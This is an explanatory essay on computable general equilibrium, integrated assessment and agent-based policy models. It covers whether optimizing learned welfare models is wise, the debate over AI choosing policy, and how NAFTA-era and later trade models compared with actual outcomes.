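# What the record of large policy simulation models says about optimizing learned welfare models

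## Policy simulation models and what it means to optimize one

A policy simulation model is a computer model that predicts how a policy, such as a tariff, a limit on carbon emissions or a school closure, would affect a society or economy. Governments have used such models for decades, often to assess a proposal that officials had already drafted. An AI system could instead search all the policies that a model accepts as input and pick the one with the highest predicted benefit to society. Whether anyone should let it do so depends partly on how accurate earlier models were, and some of their predictions are now old enough to check.

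Three families of model are common in policy simulation. Computable general equilibrium (CGE) models represent many industries and households, with prices that adjust until supply equals demand in every market. Integrated assessment models (IAMs) combine models of the economy, the energy system and the climate to compare climate policies. Agent-based models (ABMs) simulate many individual people, firms or households, each following rules, and add up what they do.

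### The common form

Write p for the policy, s for everything else that affects the result (harvests, wars, inventions, oil prices) and y for the outcomes that the model returns, such as incomes, prices or temperatures. Then

y = f(p, s)

where f stands for the whole model. A welfare function W turns the outcomes into one number saying how good they are for society. Optimizing the model means searching the available policies for the p that makes

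W(f(p, s))

as large as possible. Nobody knows s in advance, so modellers either fix it at a central guess or draw many values at random and average the scores.

The model f can be wrong, for example by predicting that a tariff will eliminate 2,000 jobs when it eliminates 20,000. The welfare function W can be wrong even if f is right. If W counts only total income, for example, it gives the same score whether a gain goes to every household or to one. The search can also go wrong. It may stop at a policy that beats similar ones and miss a better, less similar one, or it may reach policies so unlike any tried before that no data support f's predictions about them.

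Economists considered this form well before AI. *Johansen's Contribution to CGE Modelling* (Dixon and Rimmer, 2010) describes "programming models" of the 1960s and early 1970s in which production across the whole economy is set to maximize a welfare function, within the limits of technology and resources. Leif Johansen had taken a different approach in 1960. In his model of Norway, now recognized as the first CGE model, each household maximizes its own satisfaction, each industry minimizes its own costs, and prices coordinate their decisions. Nobody inside such a model maximizes W, though a person or program outside it may try to do so by testing one policy after another.

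### A CGE model with two industries and a tariff

Johansen's model had 22 industries, but an invented country with two is enough to show the mechanism. The country has 100 workers. Some grow wheat, all of it for export, and the others build cars for sale at home. Each worker produces one unit of either good. Households buy both home-built and foreign cars, and the wheat exports pay for the foreign ones. World prices stay at 1 per unit. Without a tariff, households buy 50 cars of each kind.

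Most such models follow the economist Paul Armington in treating goods from different countries as different products, so that a German car is not the same good as a Japanese car. Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, give the standard formula. With equal weights on home cars h and foreign cars m, it reads

q = (½h^ρ + ½m^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where q measures what households get out of the mixture. The Armington elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), sets how readily buyers switch between home and foreign goods. Households that want the most q for their money buy foreign and home cars in the ratio

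m/h = (home price ÷ foreign price)^σ

Now the government puts a 10% tariff on foreign cars and pays the revenue back to households. Home cars still cost 1 because car workers can always earn the wheat wage instead. Foreign cars now cost 1.1, so m/h falls from 1 to 1/1.1^σ. With an elasticity of 2, purchases of foreign cars drop from 50 to about 45, five workers move from wheat to cars, and q falls by about 0.2%. With an elasticity of 8, the same tariff from the same starting point cuts purchases to about 32, moves eighteen workers, and lowers q by about 0.9%.

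If q is also the welfare score, a search over tariffs picks zero at either elasticity, because world prices are fixed. A country big enough to push down the prices that foreigners charge can gain from a tariff, so even the sign of the effect may depend on assumptions. According to The Star's *Trump's tariffs had little impact on GDP in 2025, but raised revenue* (2026), the economists Pablo Fajgelbaum and Amit Khandelwal estimate that the net welfare effect of the 2025 US tariffs was between a gain of 0.1% of GDP and a loss of 0.13%. The result depends partly on how far demand is assumed to shift to home-produced goods.

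A working CGE model has many more industries, each buying inputs from the others, and a computer finds the wages and prices at which every market clears. The modeller solves the model with the old tariff and again with the new one, then reports the difference. Many governments rely on the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), a network based at Purdue University that supplies a model and the data for it. By 2010, Dixon and Rimmer counted 7,500 practitioners in 150 countries in that network alone.

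CGE models are best known for their use in assessing trade agreements. The US International Trade Commission used one in 2019 to assess the agreement that replaced NAFTA, the earlier pact between the United States, Mexico and Canada. US law required that assessment before Congress could consider the deal, according to CSIS's *The Road to Ratification*. Economists have also used CGE models to estimate the cost of the US Clean Air Act and the effects of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. UK trade officials assume, as in the wheat-and-cars example, that all displaced workers find other jobs in the long run, according to the government's *Technical annexes accompanying scoping assessment*. Under that assumption, a search over trade policies can never find one that causes lasting unemployment in the model, even if some would in reality.

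### An IAM in four steps

*Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents the current version of DICE, the most widely used IAM. The model's core is four steps that the computer repeats for each five-year period.

1. Capital and labour produce output Y. Climate damage takes a share Ω of it and the cost of cutting emissions takes a share Λ, which leaves (1 − Ω)(1 − Λ)Y.
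2. Emissions equal output times its carbon intensity, times (1 − μ), where μ is the share of emissions that policy removes.
3. Emissions build up in the atmosphere and warm the planet. Each doubling of carbon dioxide eventually adds about 3 °C.
4. Warming T causes damage according to a damage function, Ω = ψ₁T + ψ₂T², and that damage lowers output in step 1.

The policy is the path of μ over time. A higher μ lowers output now and raises it later. Barrage and Nordhaus put the cost of removing all emissions at 11% of output in 2020, falling to 2.7% by 2100.

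The damage function is the weakest part of the model. It puts the loss at 3.1% of output at 3 °C of warming. Of this, 1.6 points come from published damage studies, 1 point from a study of tipping points, and 0.5 points from the modellers' own judgement about what the studies leave out. The modellers calibrated the function for warming of up to 4 °C and consider it poorly suited to anything higher. The function still produces a value at 6 °C, and an optimizer will use that value if its search reaches such temperatures.

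For W, Barrage and Nordhaus add up the utility of consumption across all generations, weighted by population and discounted over time. Two of the parameters are ethical choices: how much less a future generation's welfare counts simply because it comes later, and how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people grow richer. Together these help to set the discount rate, which matters a great deal. At a constant 4.5% a year, roughly the near-term rate in the 2023 version, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $1.20 today. At 2% it counts as almost $14. (In DICE the rate declines over time, which softens the effect.)

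Regulators have mostly used IAMs to calculate the social cost of carbon, the monetary value of the damage from one extra ton of carbon dioxide. US agencies used this figure to weigh regulations for more than two decades, as the journalist Lisa Friedman reported, and the Biden administration relied on it to tighten limits on cars, power plants, factories and refineries. That use has largely stopped in the United States. In May, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) told agencies that the government no longer keeps a uniform estimate and that the cases requiring one would be "few to none". Its reasons include uncertainty about damages, growth, technology and the right discount rate.

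### An ABM with households and firms

Delli Gatti and Reissl built an ABM of Lombardy with 2,800 households and 300 firms, which *How to design virus containment policies* (2022) cites as a relatively small one. In a simple model of this kind, each simulated month might run as follows:

- each firm looks at last month's sales and plans a little more output if it sold out, a little less if stock remained
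- the firm hires or dismisses workers to match the plan, and borrows from a bank if it cannot cover the wages
- each household spends a set share of its income, visits a few firms at random and buys from the cheapest one with stock left
- firms that cannot repay their loans close, and the computer updates everyone's money before the next month starts.

Total sales to households give a rough measure of GDP. A policy changes the rules or the circumstances. For example, a lockdown might shut a third of the firms for two months. No equation forces supply to equal demand, so unsold goods and unemployment can persist. Who meets whom is random, so the modeller runs the simulation many times and averages the results.

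*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023) scaled this idea up to the whole Austrian economy, with 64 industries and millions of simulated people and firms, and applied it to the effects of COVID-19 lockdowns. Epidemic modellers also used ABMs widely during the pandemic. The policies they compared included distancing, school closures, contact tracing and the order of vaccination (*Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*, 2026). The standard complaint about ABMs is that they have too many free parameters. In its bluntest form, which Poledna and colleagues report, the criticism is that a modeller with enough parameters can match an ABM to any pattern in the data.

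### Forecasts, policy effects and tests

A forecast is a prediction of what will happen as a result of all causes together, while a policy-effect prediction covers only the difference that a policy makes, with other causes held fixed. The two can differ greatly. The UK and India concluded a trade agreement in 2025, and the UK government's *Impact assessment of the Free Trade Agreement between the UK and India* predicts that it will raise trade between them by nearly 39% in the long run, and UK GDP by 0.13%, compared with having no agreement. Other causes had already nearly doubled that trade since 2019. The Department for Business and Trade's *Technical note of the preliminary economic impacts of the UK-India Free Trade Agreement* (2025) states that the results "are not forecasts".

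If trade triples by 2040, that will neither confirm nor refute the 39% figure, because nobody will have seen a 2040 without the agreement. A fair check has to separate the policy's effect from every other shock, which is a recurring difficulty in judging trade models.

Optimizing a model relies on its estimates of how policies affect outcomes. If a model scores every policy ten points too high, its ranking is still correct. A model may forecast well while policy stays the same, yet rank new policies badly because it misestimates the effects of changing policy.

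Fitting known data is weak evidence on either count. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that it reproduces the data of a base period. In the wheat-and-cars example, the model reproduces the base year (50 cars of each kind) exactly whether the elasticity is 2 or 8. A modeller therefore cannot use the base year to determine which elasticity is right, although one implies nearly four times the loss of the other. Kehoe and colleagues note that, in practice, estimates of the elasticity are sensitive to the calibration strategy.

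An out-of-sample test is harder to pass, because it compares a model's predictions with data not used to build or tune it. Poledna and colleagues calibrated their model to reproduce the Austrian economy in a given quarter, ran it forward, and compared the results with data from later quarters. This tests the model's forecasts, but it shows less about the effects of a policy that Austria had never tried.

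### What "learned" adds

A learned welfare model is fitted to data and scores policies by their predicted effect on social welfare. The fitted parts may include parameters, such as an Armington elasticity estimated from trade records, and behavioural rules, such as how simulated households spend. They may also include welfare weights, such as how much an extra pound for a poor household should count against one for a rich household, inferred from surveys or past political choices.

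Fitting models to data is not new, since Poledna and colleagues already took much of their agents' behaviour from data, but people specify less of a learned model's form beforehand. In DICE, an economist who doubts the damage function can find it, read it and replace it. A learned model may be a neural network, a program that computes its answer using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, none of which need correspond to damage, prices or jobs.

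Johansen could trace a surprising result through his model equation by equation, which nobody can do with a large neural network. His model's results filled a table of 3,956 entries, one for the response of each of 86 outcomes to each of 46 inputs. According to Dixon and Rimmer, he looked at every entry and checked the pattern against a one-sector model simple enough to reason through by hand. One entry had an unexpected sign, showing that a rise in employment reduced the output of equipment. This happened because higher employment raised demand for housing, so capital moved into buildings and less equipment remained to maintain.

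A further difficulty is that these systems are usually trained to predict, and accurate prediction does not ensure a correct estimate of a policy's effects. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) contrasts a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella with a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. The person needs to know only the chance of rain, while the policymaker needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Machine learning does well on umbrella problems because it tunes a model to predict new cases accurately, but the paper warns that, without many further assumptions, this gives no very useful guarantee about the model's individual coefficients. Tariffs and carbon limits are closer to the rain dance, since governments adopt them to change the outcome.

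Whether AI should choose policy became a public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills also cited a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagines one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people, perhaps on a basis "derived from human values". Such systems would score outcomes with a learned welfare function and act on the scores. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, publicly opposed any "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea terrible.

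Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Newsweek). He said that AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. Policy optimization has elements of both. Working out which tariff scores highest is a task, but if a government adopts whatever tariff scores highest, the model's output determines the policy.

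## Three readings of the record

People who study large policy models disagree about whether a government should ever adopt a policy because it scored highest. Some oppose this outright, arguing that the models are least reliable for untried policies and that a search for the highest score can easily lead to one. Others blame past failures on particular models and expect better models to be more trustworthy. A third group, between these two, would use models to compare policies and reject bad ones, but not to pick the best one.

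### The case against optimizing

Douglass Lee made an early version of this case in his 1973 article "Requiem for Large-Scale Models", which criticized the first generation of land-use models. Planners had built these models to predict how cities would develop. *The case for microsimulation frameworks for integrated urban models* (Miller 2018) lists the "seven sins" Lee found in them, including covering too much at once, working at too coarse a scale, and needing too much data and money. In Miller's view, perhaps the most important charge was that the models were neither good engineering nor good science, because they had little practical use and lacked sound theory.

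Forty years later, *Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2013) called IAMs "close to useless as tools for policy analysis", partly because their results depend heavily on inputs that the modeller is free to choose. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015) compared two estimates of the social cost of carbon. William Nordhaus arrived at $11 a ton, whereas the emission cuts that Nicholas Stern found optimal implied more than $200. Most of the gap came from the discount rate, although the two used different models. Better climate data would not settle the disagreement over the discount rate, because it is largely about the welfare function.

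Pindyck's complaint about the damage function concerns the model itself. In the version of DICE that he examined, warming of T degrees destroys this share of GDP:

1 − 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

He argued that modellers had made the formula up "out of thin air", and that T³ would be as easy to defend as T². If π₁ is zero and modellers choose π₂ so that 3 °C of warming costs 3% of GDP, then at 1.5 °C the two versions differ by less than half a percent of GDP, which would be hard to detect in economic records. At 6 °C, the loss is about 11% with T² and about 20% with T³. "Thin air" is too harsh for the current DICE, which draws partly on published damage studies, but those studies are little help at 6 °C.

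Modellers often respond to such doubts by giving each parameter a range of values, running the model thousands of times and averaging the results. Pindyck replies that nobody knows the right ranges either. Varying π₁ and π₂ also cannot show that the exponent should have been 3.

In *Escape from model-land*, Thompson and Smith (2019) extend the criticism to models in general. They use "model-land" to mean the hypothetical world in which a model's assumptions are true. They list signs that a researcher may be living there, and the first is trying to "optimise anything regarding the future".

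Their argument depends on how often anyone can check the model. In what they call weather-like tasks, forecasters make the same kind of prediction hundreds of times and learn how far to trust the model. In climate-like tasks, which include predicting the effects of many large policies, the result arrives too late or the situation occurs only once, as when a country leaves a currency union.

Thompson and Smith also show why a small mistake in a model's equations may not stay small. In the butterfly effect, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many slightly different starting points. But if the equations themselves are slightly wrong, every run repeats the mistake, and the predictions can still end up far from reality. Thompson and Smith call this the hawkmoth effect. The mathematics applies to systems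 that evolve over time, such as the weather. A CGE model that only compares two equilibria doesn't evolve over time, so the effect applies to it more as an analogy than as a theorem.

Climate scientists already allow for errors of this kind. Their models produced a 90% range for the global temperature in 2100, but in 2013 the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, judged that the true figure had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside it. Thompson and Smith give a less encouraging example from economics, where many central banks relied on models with no financial sector. That omission may well have made a banking collapse like that of 2007–08 impossible in the models. Someone searching for the best policy in such a model would have found no reason to guard against one.

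Put together, these points make the following argument:

1. Tests against real outcomes show how well a model predicts the effects of policies similar to those already tried.
2. Every large policy model has the wrong form somewhere, and the resulting errors may be large for policies unlike any already tried.
3. Running the model with many different parameter values does not reveal these errors, because every run uses the same form.
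4. Optimization searches all the policies that the model accepts, including untried ones, and picks by score alone.
5. The winning policy may therefore owe its score to an error that no available test could catch, so a government should not adopt it because of that score.

The Lucas critique, that people adapt to a new policy and so change the relationships estimated under the old one, is one reason to believe premise 2. The argument does not establish how often the highest-scoring policy ranks first because of an error in the model. It also leaves open what a government should do instead, since a minister who chooses an untried policy without a model also has no evidence from its past use.

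### The case for better models

Supporters of better models take up that last point. Their case runs as follows:

1. Past failures have identifiable causes, such as thin data, coarse averages, and assumptions that modellers made only to keep the equations solvable.
2. Faster computers and more detailed records now allow modellers to remove many of those causes.
3. A government that ignores models still has to choose policies, and it then relies on beliefs about cause and effect that few people check.
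4. The fair comparison is therefore with the choices that governments make without the model. A model that leads to better choices deserves more influence, including over which policies to try.

Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, review how ABMs can drop the assumptions of standard economic models. These often include perfect rationality and smooth, continuous responses, which real people and firms may not show. They note that Kenneth Judd's 1998 textbook on numerical methods covers agents who differ from one another only in its last chapter, and only two at a time. ABMs can now include very large numbers of such agents, with behaviour based on experiments and on administrative or commercial records.

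Axtell and Farmer see ABMs mainly as a complement to standard models. They expect evidence to show which works better where the two compete, and they call for a more serious effort to start gathering it. Their programme is therefore partly a prediction about models that do not exist yet.

Miller makes a similar case for city planning, in direct reply to Lee. He favours microsimulation, which models each person, household and firm separately, and argues that it can avoid at least five of the seven sins. Coarseness is the clearest example, since a model of individual households can show who gains and who loses from a new rail line. He thinks data are no longer the obstacle they were in 1973. As for cost, cities spend billions on transport, so a model that improved their spending decisions even slightly could pay for itself.

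Miller concedes that the lack of sound theory is still a serious concern. Microsimulation is a way to organize the computation, and a modeller can use it with bad theory as easily as with good. Thompson and Smith go further, warning that extra detail can make a model less accurate because small changes interact in ways that are hard to calibrate. If they are right, fixing a model's known faults one by one will not reliably improve its predictions, and premise 2 is weaker than it looks.

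Better models could simply inform officials, as most models do now. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Social Environment Design Should be Further Developed for AI-based Policy-Making*, propose a larger role. In their framework an AI system, which they call the principal, chooses policy inside a simulated economy. Each round has four steps:

1. The participants, who may be people or AI agents, report their preferences, and a voting rule turns these into a welfare function.
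2. The principal looks for the policy that scores highest on that function.
3. The participants respond to the policy by pursuing their own interests.
4. The economy's final state becomes the starting point for the next round, and the participants vote again.

Using p for the policy and W for its welfare score, as before, the principal's task in step 2 is to

maximize W(p), subject to D(p₀, p) ≤ δ

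where D measures how far the new policy p is from a starting policy p₀, and δ is the largest change allowed.

The vote matters because different welfare functions can rank the same policies differently. Suppose one policy gives three people utilities of 1, 10 and 10, while another gives each of them 6. The utilitarian function adds the utilities, so the first policy scores higher, by 21 to 18. The egalitarian function takes the utility of the worst-off person, so the second policy scores higher, by 6 to 1. A third option, Nash welfare, multiplies the three utilities and takes the cube root, and the second policy again scores higher, by 6 to about 4.6.

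Zhang and colleagues illustrate the framework with a game in which players collect apples. If the players strip an area bare, its apples never grow back. The principal sets tax rates for three brackets and divides the revenue equally. The players' preferences determine how much weight the principal gives to the total harvest and how much to the player with the fewest apples. The example has no limit on policy change. Zhang and colleagues published it without experimental results because their purpose was to set out a research agenda. They list realistic modelling of human behaviour among the unsolved problems, and ask when simulation is useful and when it fails.

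*Social Environment Design (SED)* is partly a response to how badly governments choose policies now. Officials may put re-election or special interests ahead of the public, and they struggle to foresee a policy's long-term effects. The slides for a talk on the proposal include a blunter criticism, "Our federal government doesn't work well."

*Knowledge Twins* (Mulgan, 2026) gives a reason to take the comparison seriously. Mulgan argues that every part of a government relies on some model of how the world works, even if nobody has written it down. Voters and journalists give these beliefs only rough scrutiny during an election campaign. Economic policy gets closer scrutiny because independent institutes examine the assumptions behind fiscal plans. Mulgan wants every ministry to publish its views on what causes what, so that outsiders can examine them.

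Political errors are harder to count than model errors. The UK government's GDP prediction for its agreement with India gave later researchers a number to check, while a minister's promise that a deal will "boost growth" gives them almost nothing. A long list of failed models may only reflect that difference. Showing that models choose better than politicians, however, would require measuring both. The *Social Environment Design (SED)* slides leave open which baseline to use.

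### The case for limited use

Thompson and Smith do not want governments to abandon models, and neither does Pindyck, who values simple IAMs for teaching and for organizing ideas. A model may be good enough for some purposes and not for others. Robert Lempert's work on decisions under deep uncertainty, where people cannot agree on the right model or on the odds, belongs to this school. So does a 2020 manifesto on how models can serve society, in which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues urge modellers to disclose their assumptions and what they do not know.

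An invented example shows the main idea. A government is considering three climate policies, and experts regard three damage functions as plausible. The model gives these welfare scores:

| Policy | Mild damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | −2 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The choice between A and B depends on how likely each damage function is. If all three are equally likely, B averages 6 and A averages 5. If mild damage is twice as likely as either of the others, A averages 6.75 and B averages 6.25. C scores below B in every column, so it can't be the best policy whatever the odds. Running the model also revealed that A does harm if damage is severe.

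The general argument is:

1. Experts often consider several versions of a model plausible and cannot agree on the odds of each.
2. The highest-scoring policy can change from one version to the next, so naming a single winner may require odds that nobody can defend.
3. Some policies score worse than an alternative in every plausible version, and showing this requires no odds at all.
4. Officials should therefore use models to reject those policies and to find the conditions under which the others fail. They should then choose among the remaining policies themselves and explain their reasons.

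Pindyck proposes something similar for climate policy. He would ask experts how likely a catastrophe is. They might, for example, give a 20% chance of losing 10% of GDP in 50 years' time, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing 50%, which implies an expected loss of 7.5% of GDP. Officials would then calculate the benefit of avoiding that loss at a range of discount rates. If the benefit stayed large throughout the range, they would have grounds for strict limits on emissions without agreeing on one rate or on a damage function. The probabilities are still opinions, as Pindyck admits, but anyone can see and dispute them.

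Models can also help people recognize when not to use them. Thompson and Smith worked with the START Network, a group of humanitarian organizations, on releasing aid before a disaster strikes. Forecasts of heatwaves in Pakistan are reliable several days ahead, which is long enough to act. For some other hazards, Thompson and Smith expect the forecasts to contain almost no useful information, and they would advise aid workers to decide on other grounds. Some of their forecasting systems display a "purple light" when the model enters conditions where people should not interpret its output as usual.

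Rejecting policies is safe only if the plausible versions do not all contain the same mistake. For example, if every version of a trade model uses the UK officials' assumption about displaced workers, a policy whose main benefit is preventing lasting unemployment could be rejected under all of them.

When there are only three policies to consider, people can easily discuss those the model doesn't rule out. But a tariff schedule has thousands of entries, and a model might leave millions of possible schedules. Someone still has to draw up a shortlist, and may well do so by taking the highest scores. Supporters of better models would add that a government gives up real benefits if it refuses to optimize a good model.

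### Questions that evidence could settle

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much say people should keep over policy even if using a model would lead to better choices. Much of the rest depends on four questions of fact.

1. Do the models predict policy effects? Researchers can compare predictions published before a policy began with later estimates of the difference it made. Opponents of optimization expect the errors to grow as policies become less familiar. Supporters of better models expect newer and more detailed models to do better. For limited use, it may be enough that models usually put policies in the right order, even if they get the size of the effects wrong. A fair test would also score a simple rival, such as predicting no effect, and the officials' own expectations where a record exists.

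2. Does optimization enlarge the models' errors? Goodhart's law, that a measure can stop tracking a goal once people aim at the measure, suggests that it might. To find out, researchers can take the policy that scored highest on one model and evaluate it on a second model, or in a field trial. They can then do the same for policies picked at random. If the winner falls short of its predicted score by much more than the random policies do, optimization has made the errors worse.

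3. Do learned models differ in kind from older ones? A learned model might pick up patterns that no economist would think to include, or it might fail on new policies as older models do. A direct test would hide the results of some policies while fitting the model, then compare its predictions for those policies with the predictions of a conventional model. Developers often use weaker tests. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) criticizes the common practice of judging simulated societies by how plausible their transcripts look.

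4. Do limits on optimization remove the harm at an acceptable cost? The cap on policy change that Zhang and colleagues propose is one such limit, and a rule that people must approve the winning policy is another. Testing a limit means running the search with and without it, then checking the chosen policies against real outcomes or a more reliable model. Researchers need to count both the harmful policies that the limit blocked and the good ones. A ban on every untried policy would block many mistakes, but it would also have blocked the first carbon tax.

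## How trade and tax models compared with what happened

NAFTA is the best-documented test of whether CGE models predict policy effects. Economists published detailed predictions before it took effect in 1994. The United States, Canada and Mexico cut the tariffs between them to almost nothing by 2005, and customs records show how much each industry traded before and after.

### Predictions made before NAFTA

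Timothy Kehoe's *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models* (2003) compared the predictions of three prominent NAFTA models with trade data. He found that the models drastically underestimated the growth of trade within North America and missed much of how that growth differed between industries.

The Brown-Deardorff-Stern (BDS) model, one of the three in *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015), predicted that NAFTA would raise Canada's exports by 4.3% relative to its GDP. The actual rise between 1989 and 2008 was 66.7%. For US exports, the model predicted a rise of 2.9%, and the actual rise was 39.2%. Its prediction for Mexican exports was proportionally closer, at 50.8% compared with an actual rise of 120.3%.

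These totals are an imperfect test of the model, because trade was growing for other reasons and Mexico had begun to open its economy before NAFTA. But general growth in trade can't easily explain why the model was wrong about which industries would gain. It predicted that Mexico's share of US textile imports would grow by 15%, but the share grew by 292%. It also predicted that Mexico's share of US chemical imports would fall by 6%, but that share rose by 46%.

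A model of the Mexican economy by Horacio Sobarzo, on which Kehoe had also worked, did no better. Kehoe (2014), in *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform*, compared its predictions with the growth of Mexico's imports from the United States and Canada, relative to Mexican GDP, in 21 industries. These are seven of them:

| Industry | Predicted growth (%) | Actual growth, 1989–2009 (%) |
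|---|---|---|
| Non-electrical machinery | 20.7 | 115.8 |
| Iron and steel | 17.7 | 92.0 |
| Wood | 11.7 | 2.9 |
| Metal products | 9.5 | 94.8 |
| Textiles | −1.2 | 131.3 |
| Chemicals | −2.7 | 218.5 |
| Food | −5.0 | 128.8 |

Kehoe summarized the fit with the correlation between predicted and actual growth across industries, which is 1 if the two rise together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation for all 21 industries, with more weight on those that trade more, was −0.12. Kehoe wrote in *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms* that the correlations for the models he and others presented in 1992 "average about zero".

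The Armington assumption accounts for part of the failure. Suppose that households in the wheat-and-cars example give unequal weights to home cars (a) and foreign cars (b). The demand formula then becomes

m/h = (b/a)^σ × (home price ÷ foreign price)^σ

Removing a 10% tariff multiplies m/h by 1.1^σ, whatever the weights. That is a factor of 1.21 if σ is 2, and 2.14 if σ is 8. Modellers infer the weights from existing trade, so if households buy almost no foreign cars today, the model predicts that they will still buy almost none after the tariff is removed.

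Kehoe and Kim Ruhl examined every pair of countries with usable data for 1980 to 2005 and found that real trade behaved differently. After a trade agreement, it grew disproportionately in goods that the partners had previously traded little or not at all. In 1989, about 1,300 little-traded products together made up a tenth of Canada's exports to Mexico, the same share as the six biggest products.

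A government choosing a trade policy may care more about welfare than about which industries trade. Kehoe and Kehoe reviewed four teams' results in *Capturing NAFTA's Impact With Applied General Equilibrium Models*. The models predicted welfare gains of 2% to 5% of GDP for Mexico, about 0.1% for the United States and none for Canada. Fox and colleagues note that later studies also found small effects on welfare, employment and prices. The early models therefore look better on this point.

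But nobody can observe a welfare effect directly. Researchers calculate it from trade and prices with the help of another model. Kehoe and colleagues give a formula that holds for a wide class of modern trade models:

welfare after ÷ welfare before = (λ after ÷ λ before)^(−1/ε)

Here λ is the share of spending that goes to home-produced goods, and ε measures how strongly imports respond to trade costs. The formula covers costs that are pure waste, such as border delays. A tariff differs because the government keeps the revenue. If ε is 5 and an agreement lowers λ from 90% to 85%, welfare rises by about 1.1%. A model that predicted a fall only to 89% would predict a gain of about 0.2%. Under these models, underestimating the trade that an agreement creates also means underestimating its welfare gain.

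### Later agreements and a simple rival

Later models might have done better than the early ones of 1992, so Kehoe and colleagues tested the standard GTAP model on four trade agreements that began between 2004 and 2008. For each agreement, they calibrated the model to 2004 data, set all tariffs between the two partners to zero and left every other tariff unchanged. They then compared the predicted change in each industry's trade with the actual change between 2002 and 2015, measured relative to the exporter's GDP.

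They also tested a simple predictor. They ranked the products that one partner sold to the other from least to most traded, then took products from the bottom of the ranking until these made up a tenth of all the trade. The predictor is the share of an industry's trade that comes from these little-traded products. A higher share predicts faster growth for the industry. The predictor uses no information about tariffs, wages or production.

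| Exporter | Importer | Correlation with actual changes: GTAP | Correlation with actual changes: little-traded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia | United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States | Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile | United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China | Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile | China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China | New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
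| New Zealand | China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | | 0.00 | 0.49 |

On average, GTAP was no better than a random ordering at predicting which industries would grow most. The little-traded share did better in all eight cases, though only barely for Chile's exports to China.

The little-traded share had one advantage over GTAP, because Kehoe and Ruhl found the pattern in data up to 2005, by which time two of the four agreements had begun. For the two that began later, China's agreements with Chile and New Zealand, the little-traded share still averages 0.44, against −0.07 for GTAP.

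A larger problem is that the little-traded share does not predict a policy's effect. It would be the same if the two governments had never signed an agreement. Trade in these products also grows quickly during rapid economic growth, so the indicator may partly pick up trade that would have appeared anyway. An official cannot use it to decide which tariff to cut. Kehoe calls the method "atheoretical" and hopes it will lead to models that explain the pattern.

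He and his co-authors have taken a step in that direction by combining the indicator with the size of the tariff cut and an elasticity estimated from earlier trade. This version predicted that Mexico's imports would grow by 91% in metal products and 95% in food, much closer to the actual figures than Sobarzo's predictions. But it also predicted 246% for leather, which grew by 60%. The correlation between predicted and actual growth across the 21 industries was 0.47.

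Kehoe and colleagues then tested a newer kind of trade model on NAFTA. Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro had built it on work by Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, in which productivity varies from product to product and buyers choose the cheapest supplier. Across the six trade flows between the three countries, the correlation between the model's predictions and actual changes averaged −0.01, compared with 0.33 for the little-traded share. The model's correlations ranged from 0.54 for US exports to Mexico to −0.68 for Mexican exports to Canada.

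Removing the model's input-output links made almost no difference to the average correlation. These links, which most CGE models contain, record what each industry buys from the others, so a tariff on steel raises the cost of making cars. They are one of the main reasons officials choose CGE models for questions about industries. With only the NAFTA tariff cuts fed in, the average correlation was −0.06 with the links and −0.05 without them. Kehoe and colleagues call this result "disturbing", but they still think the links matter and suggest that economists may be building them into the models in the wrong way.

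Adding input-output links left the predictions here about as accurate as before, even though such links are the kind of realistic detail that advocates of better models want to add.

### Rerunning NAFTA with newer models

Fox and colleagues at the US International Trade Commission reached a much more favourable result in a 2015 draft. They simulated NAFTA with the latest GTAP model and with Shikher's version of the Eaton-Kortum model. In the simulations, they removed tariffs and non-tariff barriers such as quotas, after converting the non-tariff barriers into equivalent tariffs. Then they compared predicted and actual changes in import shares for eight broad industries from 1989 to 2008.

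Shikher's model had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes, compared with 0.86 for standard GTAP and 0.31 for the original Brown-Deardorff-Stern predictions. When Fox and colleagues set every Armington elasticity in GTAP to 8, its correlation rose to 0.90.

A rerun like this is weaker evidence than a prediction published in advance. By 2015, economists knew how NAFTA had turned out and how the first models had failed. Even careful researchers who know the outcome may choose a model, elasticities, years and a measure of success that make the fit look good. The rerun also used information that did not exist before NAFTA, including the model Eaton and Kortum published in 2002 and estimates of non-tariff barriers from 1999 to 2001. The GTAP test by Kehoe and colleagues was also a rerun, but they used the model's standard settings and one procedure for all four agreements, which left them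 less room to choose.

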